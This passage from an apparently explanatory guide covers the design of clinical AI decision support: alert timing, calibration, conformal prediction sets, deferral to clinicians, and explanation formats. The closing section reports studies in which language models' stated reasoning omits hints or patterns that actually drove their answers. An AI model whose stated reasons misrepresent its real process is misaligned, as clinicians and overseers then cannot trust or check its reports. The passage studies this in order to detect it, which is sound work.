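These numbers imply that, without the tool, the raters found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. Such errors are much more common than sepsis. If half of 1,000 visits contained an error, a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce 400 true alerts and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alerts would be correct. AI Consult's success is therefore weak evidence that a similar design would work for a rare emergency. The raters also worked from written records, so part of the improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

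The team compared clinicians who saw the alerts with clinicians for whom the software logged alerts without showing them. After a month, the two groups differed only slightly in how often a visit ended with a red alert still in place, even though Penda's reviewers considered the red alerts generally sound. Managers then added coaching, recruited respected colleagues to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell substantially. The share in which a red alert appeared at all also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the problem beforehand.

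Using rankings to encourage use could also encourage automation bias, because clinicians can improve their ranking by following every red alert, including the wrong ones. Reviewing whether each change was correct would be safer. Red alerts still appeared in about a third of visits, so interruptions remained frequent despite the aim of minimising cognitive load.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40% of patients had follow-up data, about 7,900 in one group and 7,300 in the other. A trial would need about 24,000 followed-up patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Penda's safety reports contained no case of the advice directly causing harm. OpenAI, which makes the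 underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

As in this study, a hospital could run a sepsis model for a few weeks before launch without showing staff its alerts, count how many each nurse would have received, and adjust the threshold before false alerts take up anyone's time.

### Displays that adapt to workload

The right moment for an alert also depends on how busy the person is. A simple way to allow for this is to adjust alerts at known stages of the task. Airliners hold back many lower-priority warnings during the take-off run, when the pilots need to concentrate and could do little about a minor fault. Pilots learn this rule in training, so the silence does not surprise them.

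A load-adaptive interface changes according to an estimate of the person's current workload. It might delay a routine message, remove secondary detail or take over a minor task when signals such as heart rate suggest overload. Wilson and Russell tested the idea in 2007 with people controlling simulated drones. Software estimated workload from physiological signals and provided help when it was high. People performed better with this help than with no help or with help at random times. The gain was larger when the trigger suited the individual, so a single setting for a whole control room may work less well. The experiment supports well-timed help in a laboratory task, but it did not test whether people in a real emergency can cope with a changing display.

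Sensors are also awkward to wear every day. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) explored an alternative, using the records that a plant's control system already keeps. In the team's formaldehyde plant simulation, these records showed how quickly operators reacted, which alarms they acknowledged or silenced, and how many procedures and plant screens they opened. Some of these measures helped predict whether an operator would handle the fault successfully. A supervisor could use them to decide when to offer help, but the same behaviour can have different causes. For example, an operator who opens many screens may be lost, or may be checking the AI's suggestion thoroughly.

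If the workload estimate is wrong, the display could remove information just as someone needs it. Even a correct estimate can cause trouble if the display changes without warning. Suppose the tank operator has learned to look at the lower left of the screen for the pressure trend, and the software replaces it with a larger pump control. The operator now has to search for the trend during the peak in workload that the change was meant to relieve. The display may also switch back and forth, because hiding detail lowers the measured load, which brings the detail back and raises the load again.

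Hidden alerts are even more dangerous, because an operator who does not know that the system is holding messages back may take its silence to mean that nothing else is wrong. The designer can reduce this risk by changing only the timing of low-priority messages, keeping critical readings in fixed places, and showing how many messages are waiting. The operator should be able to open the waiting messages at any time, and the system should release the rest only after a sustained drop in workload.

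## Showing how confident the system is

Once an alert has drawn a doctor to a case, the doctor must decide how much to rely on the system's assessment. A confidence figure can show where checking matters most. The doctor might glance at the evidence for a finding marked "98% sure" and examine one marked "60% sure" from scratch. This is safe only if findings marked 98% are right about 98 times in 100.

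### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, developers run the system on past cases with known answers, group the cases by stated confidence, and count the correct answers in each group. In the invented results below, the system was right in 65 of the 100 cases it marked "80% sure", so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points.

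| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 15 points |
| 95% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is (100 × 2 + 100 × 15 + 200 × 5) ÷ 400, or 6.75 points. This average can seem tolerable even though a doctor who stops checking at 80% confidence would face the largest gap in the table, 15 points. Designers therefore need to check calibration most closely at the confidence levels where people change what they do.

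Neural networks' confidence often needs correcting. Their last step usually converts raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities, but as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, nothing in that step makes the numbers match how often the model is right. Recalibration adjusts them after training, using cases the model has not seen. The simplest version would relabel "80%" as "65%". A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen so that the resulting confidence fits those cases better.

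Recalibration does not help the system distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The system in the table was right in 303 of 400 cases. If it marked every case "76% sure", it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help the doctor decide which cases to check.

Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Suppose a system marks its answers for 100 patients "80% sure" and gets 80 of them right. If it is right for 70 of the 80 adults but only 10 of the 20 children, the figure is too low for adults and far too high for children. A paediatrician would see "80% sure" on answers that are right half the time. Methods exist for calibrating many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues consider them impractical when there are many possible answers, because they need so much data.

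### When language models state their own confidence

A language model can write that it is 90% sure of an answer. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about medical images, calls this the most practical way to get a confidence estimate, because it needs no access to the model's internals and anyone can read the result. Citing work from 2024 and 2025, the paper adds that these figures are poorly calibrated unless developers train the model further. The model produces the "90%" in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure may have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

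Rewording the prompt does not reliably improve calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which also used medical image questions, compared several kinds of prompt. Asking a model to reason step by step brought little or no benefit, and many other variations made calibration worse. Asking for several candidate answers was the exception.

Repeated sampling worked better overall. The developer asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of answers that agree as the confidence, so eight answers of "pneumonia" out of ten would give 80%. This takes more computing, which may matter when a doctor is waiting, and a model can also make the same mistake ten times. The models tested had seven or eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the results may not apply to those. A hospital would still have to check any model's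 stated confidence against its own past cases before displaying it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of answers, called a prediction set. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, a share known as coverage. The method works with any model that scores the possible answers. For 90% coverage with 19 past cases, it goes as follows:

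1. Collect 19 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If it gave the correct diagnosis 90%, the score is 0.10. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Add one to the number of cases and multiply by the coverage: 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is the threshold. Suppose it is 0.78.
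4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and return each one that scores 0.78 or less.

For a feverish child with four candidate diagnoses, the result might look like this:

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 48% | 0.52 | Yes |
| Sepsis | 27% | 0.73 | Yes |
| Urinary infection | 17% | 0.83 | No |
| Kawasaki disease | 8% | 0.92 | No |

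The doctor sees a set of possible diagnoses, "viral infection or sepsis". If the model had given viral infection a 90% probability, the set would have contained only that diagnosis, so a longer set signals more uncertainty.

The method works because a new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 earlier scores. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer. The method can fail when new cases do not resemble the calibration cases. It still works with a poor model, but the sets are longer. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), which deals with three diagnoses related to Parkinson's disease, notes that a set of all three always includes the right one but does not help narrow the diagnosis. Coverage figures therefore mean little without the average set length.

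The guarantee is an average over many patients and many possible samples of calibration cases. With only 19 calibration cases, a hospital's actual coverage could easily be six or seven points above or below 90%. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500, which would reduce the typical deviation to little more than one point.

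Coverage is an average across patients and may not hold for any one of them. For the feverish child, the model's probabilities for viral infection and sepsis add up to 75%. If those probabilities are well calibrated, this set has a 75% chance of containing the right diagnosis, even though the method's sets contain it 90% of the time on average. Hullman and colleagues found papers that describe the sets as "personalized" or "individualized", and a doctor could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the 90% applies to each patient.

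Average coverage can also hide failure on the disease that matters most. If two of every 100 children have sepsis, a system could leave sepsis out of every set and still reach 98% coverage. Calibrating separately on sepsis cases would address this, but those cases are scarce. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. It could support an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 and skin-lesion images, but it could not support a 1% limit anywhere, because the data contained too few severe cases to do so even if there had been no errors.

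By a rough calculation, a hospital would need about 300 sepsis cases without a single miss to be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of cases. At the rate reported for two paediatric emergency departments, 0.34% of visits, it would take about 88,000 visits to see that many cases.

### How people use prediction sets

A set of possible labels can include the right one even when the model's first choice is wrong. In the cancer classification tasks in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), 79.7% of the cases the model misclassified still had the right label in the set. One breast cancer set contained three subtypes that differed in a protein called HER2, a sign that the doctor should order another test before choosing a treatment. The paper calls misclassified cases "rescued" if the set contains the right label, but a patient benefits only if the doctor then picks that label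 or orders the test.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people choose well from a set of possible answers. They randomly assigned 450 online participants to one of three tasks: recognising objects in awkward photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in a sentence. Participants had no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

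People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed answers on all three tasks, scoring 59.1% versus 55.4% on the emotion task. The gain was largest when the set held a single answer, which people could accept without weighing alternatives. The sets did not consistently save time. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people using its sets, so participants sometimes rejected good advice or chose the wrong item from a set.

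Long prediction sets are harder to use. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 599 people label images using 1,000 possible labels. For difficult images similar to the model's training data, accuracy was 74.2% when the sets were short (eight labels on average, according to the paper's table) and 52.8% when they were long (about 51 labels). The images with long sets were probably harder, so length may explain only part of the difference. But when people using sets answered wrongly, the set contained the right label about 60% of the time.

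Some designers would make people choose from the set of answers the system offers. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared this approach with one that let people pick an answer outside the set. The 2,751 participants sorted images into 16 everyday categories and were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

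This is weak support for restricting a doctor's choices. The paper's "experts" were online volunteers paid to recognise everyday objects, and they had no information that the classifier lacked. A doctor may have such information, for example if a parent has just said that the child had a seizure. Under the strict version, the doctor is also wrong whenever the set omits the right diagnosis, which happens in one case in ten at 90% coverage.

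There is less evidence from clinicians. Vazquez and Facelli (2022) reviewed the field in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* and found 14 papers, most of them written without input from practising clinicians. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) still listed a randomised trial with radiologists as future work.

The closest recent experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group saw an ordinary list of five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, now an old model, ranked from most to least likely with a short justification for each. This group was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence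 interval −4.0 to 9.0).

When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw only one diagnosis followed wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. The comparison is somewhat biased against lists, because the first item was right in 65% of cases and the single diagnosis in 75%. A conformal set would also have varied in length, which might have warned radiologists about the harder cases.

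In another small study, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on MRI scans. When they were also shown where in the image the AI was unsure, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. They may have been faster because checking was easier or because they checked less.

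It is also unclear how prediction sets affect cognitive load. Cresswell et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest that reading a set takes mental effort, but neither team measured that effort. The time results give no reason to expect a large reduction in load.

### Numbers, words, ranges, sets and silence

The same uncertainty about the feverish child could appear on the doctor's screen in five ways:

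| Format | Example | What it offers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Sepsis: 27% | Can be compared with a treatment threshold | Looks exact even if poorly calibrated |
| Words | Sepsis possible | Quick to read | People attach different probabilities to the same word |
| Range | Sepsis: 15–40% | Shows that the estimate is rough | People may ignore the ends or misread what the range means |
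| Set | Viral infection or sepsis | Keeps alternatives in view | Gives each item equal weight and can look complete |
| Silence | No estimate: blood result missing | Removes unreliable advice | Looks like "no problem" if the reason is absent |

A number is the easiest format to act on. If a department orders a lactate test for any child whose risk of sepsis is above 20%, a child with a calibrated risk of 27% gets the test. The set can't be compared with that threshold because it gives no probability for each item. For a number to work this way, though, people need to agree on what to do at each value. *Is a score enough?* argues that radiologists will interpret the same AI severity score differently, with some ordering a biopsy at 2 or 3 and others waiting. The paper did not test this in an experiment, but it is still a good reason to display the recommended action for each score.

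Words save space, and a designer can reduce disagreement about what they mean by defining them on the screen, for example "possible (10–30%)". The reader then gets most of the information from the percentage.

Ranges suit quantities better than single events. If the diverting crew need 2.3 tonnes of fuel on reaching airport B and see a forecast of 2.2 to 2.6, they know at once that the low end is unacceptable. A range around the probability of sepsis is harder to use, because the child either has sepsis or does not. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which even researchers misinterpreted 95% confidence intervals, so a busy doctor is unlikely to do better without training.

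Withholding advice is sometimes as good as giving it, or better. Zhang and colleagues also tested images that were blurred or otherwise distorted, unlike those in the model's training data. On the hardest of these, people were right 52.2% of the time without advice, 51.1% with sets averaging 91 labels, 40.9% with the model's top answer and 30.1% with its top ten. But on distorted images with shorter sets, people did much better with a set (45.1%) than without advice (23.6%). Withholding advice therefore makes sense when the system has almost nothing to offer, and a very long set is one sign of that.

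Many systems always give an answer. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". If a system withholds an answer, the display should show this and give the reason, so that a doctor does not mistake a blank space for a low risk.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

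Deferral uses confidence to decide who handles a case. The system makes the decision when it is confident enough and passes the rest to a person. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* writes the rule in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability across the possible answers:

- if entropy ≤ threshold, the system decides
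- if entropy > threshold, the clinician decides

With four possible diagnoses, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one is certain, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The child with probabilities of 48%, 27%, 17% and 8% has an entropy of about 1.7 bits. A child with 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% has about 0.6 bits. If the threshold is 1 bit, the system sends the first child's case to the doctor and decides the second itself.

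This rule doesn't account for whether the doctor would do any better. Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people working without help were also less accurate on the items for which the model produced longer sets. A better approach is to estimate how often the system and the person are each right about similar cases, then give the case to whichever is more reliable, allowing for the harm of each kind of error and the time the person would spend.

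CoDoC, a system published in 2023, took the confidence score from an existing diagnostic model and learned from past cases when to accept the model's answer and when to defer to a clinician. A later system applied the idea to liver scarring on CT scans. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. The combined system cut the number of cases needing a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

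That range is based on the number of cases, so it does not measure how much work remains. Suppose a radiologist spends 1,600 minutes reading 1,000 scans, of which 800 are easy and take one minute each, and 200 are hard and take four. If the system handles the easy scans, the radiologist's cases fall by 80%, but the reading time falls by half, to 800 minutes.

Every remaining scan is now a hard one, so the radiologist loses the easy cases that gave some rest. As with Bainbridge's plant operators, skill may also fade, because the radiologist rarely sees a normal scan. The deferral rule can also become less reliable, because it is based on radiologists' accuracy on a mixture of cases, and they may be less accurate after two hours of only difficult ones. Developers would have to measure radiologists' accuracy and workload again after deferral begins.

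When the system is confident enough to keep a case, no human checks its answer. If it is right about 98% of the 800 easy scans, it gets 16 wrong and nobody reviews them. Deferral therefore assists human decisions only in the cases the system passes on, and automates the rest. In life-critical work, the threshold needs the same scrutiny as any other automatic action, including regular human review of a random sample of the cases the system kept.

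Late deferral also leaves the person less time to decide. If a diversion system compared airports by itself until 14:09 and then passed the choice to the crew, they would have one minute before airport B was no longer an option. The system should hand over while the crew still has time to think, and show them what it has already calculated, what is still uncertain and how long they have.

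## Giving explanations that a person can check

A doctor can use a confidence figure to decide which outputs to check, but it does not help with the checking. If the sepsis software puts the feverish child's risk at 27%, the doctor still needs to know how the software reached that figure. An explanation is what the interface shows about why the system gave a particular output. It might be a list of blood results, a coloured patch on an X-ray or a paragraph of text, and each allows a different check.

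### What each kind of explanation lets a person check

| Explanation | What the doctor sees | What the doctor can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colour over the parts of an image that influenced the output | Whether that area is medically relevant | What the model found there |
| Feature contributions | "Lactate +13.5 points, pulse +8.5" | Whether the values are correct and recent | Whether they mean sepsis in this child |
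| Similar past cases | Earlier patients and their outcomes | Whether the patients are alike in ways that matter | Whether other similar patients fared differently |
| Counterfactual | "No alert if lactate were 1.8" | Whether the deciding value is reliable | Whether lowering it would make the child safer |
| Readable model | A short list of rules or points | Every step of the calculation | Whether the rules suit this child |
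| Cited source | A link to a lab result or guideline | Whether the source supports the statement | What the system left out |
| Written reasons | A paragraph of argument | Each fact, and whether the conclusion follows | Whether the text describes how the model got its answer |

Many heat maps colour the pixels where a slight change in brightness would most affect the model's score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia. A coloured patch over the lower right lung is consistent with pneumonia, but also with fluid or a tumour. A patch outside the lungs is more useful to the doctor, because it suggests that the model relied on something irrelevant.

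Feature contributions divide a prediction among the patient's measurements. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with a rule from game theory. Suppose the model gives an average child a 5% risk of sepsis. This child's lactate alone would raise the risk to 15%, the pulse alone to 10%, and both together to 27%. Lactate adds 10 points if SHAP counts it first and 17 if it counts it second. SHAP averages the two, so lactate contributes 13.5 points. The pulse adds 5 or 12, so it contributes 8.5. Together the contributions add up to 22 points, the difference between 5% and 27%. They describe the model's calculation and do not show that an infection raised the lactate.

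A counterfactual shows the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. If it shows that the alert depends on a single lactate result, and the nurse had to squeeze the child's finger hard to get the sample, the doctor knows which test to repeat. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two methods that highlight influential areas of an image. Participants rated the counterfactuals easier to understand, more trustworthy and more satisfying. They were not medical experts, and their ratings do not show whether they would have caught more errors.

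### Models simple enough to read

In her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining an opaque model is often the wrong goal. She points out that an explanation produced afterwards only approximates the model. If it matched perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which those are. She also argues that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure.

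One such model is 2HELPS2B, which Rudin helped develop to estimate the risk of seizures in hospital patients. A doctor adds up points, to a maximum of seven, for six features of the patient's history and brain recording, then reads the risk from a table. If someone has misread the recording, the doctor can correct the total by hand.

One objection is that short lists of rules work poorly for images, because rules about pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist. The philosopher Alex John London also argued in 2019 that medicine has long used treatments that work for unknown reasons, so carefully testing a system's accuracy may matter more than understanding how it works.

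People can also miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at correcting it when it made a large error on an unusual apartment. The extra information may have distracted them. A readable model is still preferable when it is as accurate as an opaque one, because auditors can inspect all of it. But a doctor using it at the bedside also needs help seeing where it might fail.

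### Explanations that help verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. For example, checking whether a highlighted route through a large maze crosses a wall is much quicker than finding a route. If the system draws its route, a person can confirm the good answers and spend time only on the bad ones. The person and the system can then do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

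Checkable explanations can help even when the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose correct answers the person can always recognise. The person accepts those answers and solves the other problems alone, which raises their accuracy to 82% (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%). The example leaves out the time spent checking the AI's wrong answers.

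Most explanations list what influenced the model, which does not show whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, making the label look justified. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who notices this then has to work out the diagnosis from the beginning, so the explanation saves no time.

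To support their claim, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than either alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the pair achieved complementary performance. In the other three, the pair also achieved it, but may have done so without help from the explanations.

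The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results had been published. All five successes came from quizzes, multiple-choice questions and mazes. The only clinical entry is an earlier study of sepsis treatment by Sivaraman and colleagues, where feature contributions did not lead to complementary performance.

When a decision requires comparing options, people need evidence about each one. Fok and Weld expect that showing someone a path to one exit would not help them find the nearest of three, but showing paths to all three would. Similarly, the diverting crew can easily check "Airport B: clear weather", but to judge whether B is better than A, they need the weather and arrival fuel for both.

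Explanations of predictions are also limited in what they let a person check. Although a doctor can verify that the child's lactate is 4.2, examining one child can't show whether a 27% risk estimate is correct. An explanation can at most show whether the evidence behind the estimate is sound.

Explanations may also help in ways other than verification. Sivaraman and colleagues would judge AI information by whether it moves a clinician's thinking forward. Their flag for unusual features led doctors to resolve a conflict in the patient's record, even though it did not verify a recommendation. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions, and accept that explanations can help developers find faults and help regulators audit a model.

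### When a check is worth the effort

An explanation that lets people check an AI's answer helps only if they do check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. On this account, over-reliance is partly a choice, which designers can influence by making checks easier. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

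In five experiments, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI gave the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Highlighting the AI's path reduced how often people accepted its wrong answers on the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but not on small and medium ones. Over-reliance was also lower when explanations were easier to follow and when payments for correct answers were higher.

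These mazes made checking unusually easy, because every wrong answer came with a path that went through a wall. A hospital system's mistakes are seldom so visible. The experiments show that people will use an easy check that works, but not how many medical explanations provide one.

As a simple rule, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm of acting on it, outweighs the time and effort of checking. Suppose an AI assistant reports that a child's lactate is 4.2 and recommends treating for sepsis. To confirm the number, the doctor has to open the record, find the laboratory page, and check the patient's name and the time of the sample, which takes four minutes. If the assistant shows the result with its sample time and a link that opens the original entry alongside, the check takes 30 seconds.

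Suppose also that one in 20 such figures is wrong, perhaps because it is old or comes from another patient, and that the doctor would spend 40 minutes to avoid acting on a wrong one. If a check always catches the error, its expected benefit is 40 ÷ 20, or two minutes. The four-minute check takes longer than that, but the 30-second check doesn't. With the shorter check, checking 20 recommendations takes 10 minutes instead of 80.

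If only one figure in 100 is wrong, the expected benefit falls to 24 seconds, and even the short check no longer seems worthwhile. The doctor may also underestimate the harm from an error, most of which the child would bear. For the child, even the four-minute check could be well worth doing.

The saving also applies only to confirming the number, not to interpreting it, and confirming one fact quickly may make the whole recommendation feel checked. Citations can be wrong, too. Wu and colleagues (2025) checked language models' medical answers and found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of GPT-4o's statements, even with web search. The link should therefore open the exact result or passage, so the doctor can see whether it supports the statement.

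### What experiments with explanations have found

Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw words highlighted as an explanation reached 88%.

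Explanations that a researcher wrote did no better. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to help when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. When the AI was unsure, also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer made people less likely to follow the AI but did not improve overall accuracy.

Clinicians also struggle to use explanations to catch mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without heat maps. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

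| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heat maps could highlight irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Clinicians could see these signs of bias, but the heat maps improved their accuracy with the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, less than half of the accuracy lost to the bias. The 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have done nothing or recovered more than half the loss.

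Another randomised experiment compared two kinds of explanation among 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong in two cases. Some saw boxes around the important areas, and others saw a typical image of the suggested disease. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were 92.8% accurate and those who saw typical images were 85.3% accurate. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with typical images, a difference that could be due to chance.

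The physicians who saw boxes also spent less time considering the advice and accepted it more readily, whether or not it was right. They did not rate the advice as clearly more useful, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the effect. Radiologists had prepared the boxes to match a high-performing AI. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment shows that the format matters, but not that either format is better than no explanation.

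Heat maps may add little once a specialist has seen the AI's prediction. The same review of medical imaging describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

Written reasoning from a language model produced a more favourable main result in a radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists find the model's errors.

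Other results from the experiment make this doubtful. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy, from 75% with short answers to 80%, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with the step-by-step reasons (30.4%) as with the short answer (30.6%). On cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasons had no significant effect. Radiologists given the reasons still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so the reasons may have some benefit, perhaps because radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses.

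Studies that include only correct advice cannot show whether explanations protect people from errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation in its own study. A stricter test is to scramble some explanations without telling the clinicians, as in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. If clinicians respond the same way to real and scrambled versions, they are probably not using the explanations to check the advice.

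### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from the "portable" label in the corner of an X-ray, because it has learned that X-rays from portable machines, which are used for patients too sick to leave their beds, often show pneumonia. An explanation that cites a shadow in the right lung would be plausible but unfaithful. A heat map highlighting the label would look absurd, but it would be faithful and would expose the fault.

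For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. An explanation that leads the radiologist to a real shadow that settles the diagnosis has served its purpose, even if the model never used the shadow. But someone deciding whether to rely on the model for the next patient needs to know that it relies on labels. Faithfulness matters most when the person cannot settle the answer from the available evidence.

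Clinicians can often judge an AI's explanation only by how plausible it seems. When Zhu and colleagues tested AICare, one kidney specialist said that its emphasis on sodium and a hormone she seldom considered "opened up my thinking". Another lost trust when it emphasised a test that she thought irrelevant. A third noticed that the written summary mentioned digestive disease although the value in the record was zero. Her objection was the safest because she could check it against the data. Doctors who judge reasons by how familiar they seem can miss mistakes that fit their expectations and reject correct findings that surprise them.

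Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they made a heat map from a trained network, then replaced what the network had learned with random numbers, one layer at a time, and made the map again. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. In the other, they trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

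Some popular methods failed. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps even after much of the network had been randomised, and these looked much like the output of a simple program that outlines edges. Such a map can trace a lung clearly without showing how the model reached its diagnosis. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change when the network was randomised. Later researchers have argued that the results depend partly on the task and on how the testers randomise the network. Passing also doesn't prove that a map is faithful, so the tests are best used to rule methods out. There is also reason to doubt a map that changes sharply after a tiny change to the image.

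Language models' stated reasons can also be unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found a similar problem in newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have since replaced both and may behave differently.

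If a child's referral letter says "probably viral", a model might repeat that diagnosis because of the letter but cite only the child's temperature and blood results. The doctor could then mistake the letter's opinion for an independent second opinion. To reduce this risk, the hospital could run the model with and without the letter and tell the doctor if the answer changes.

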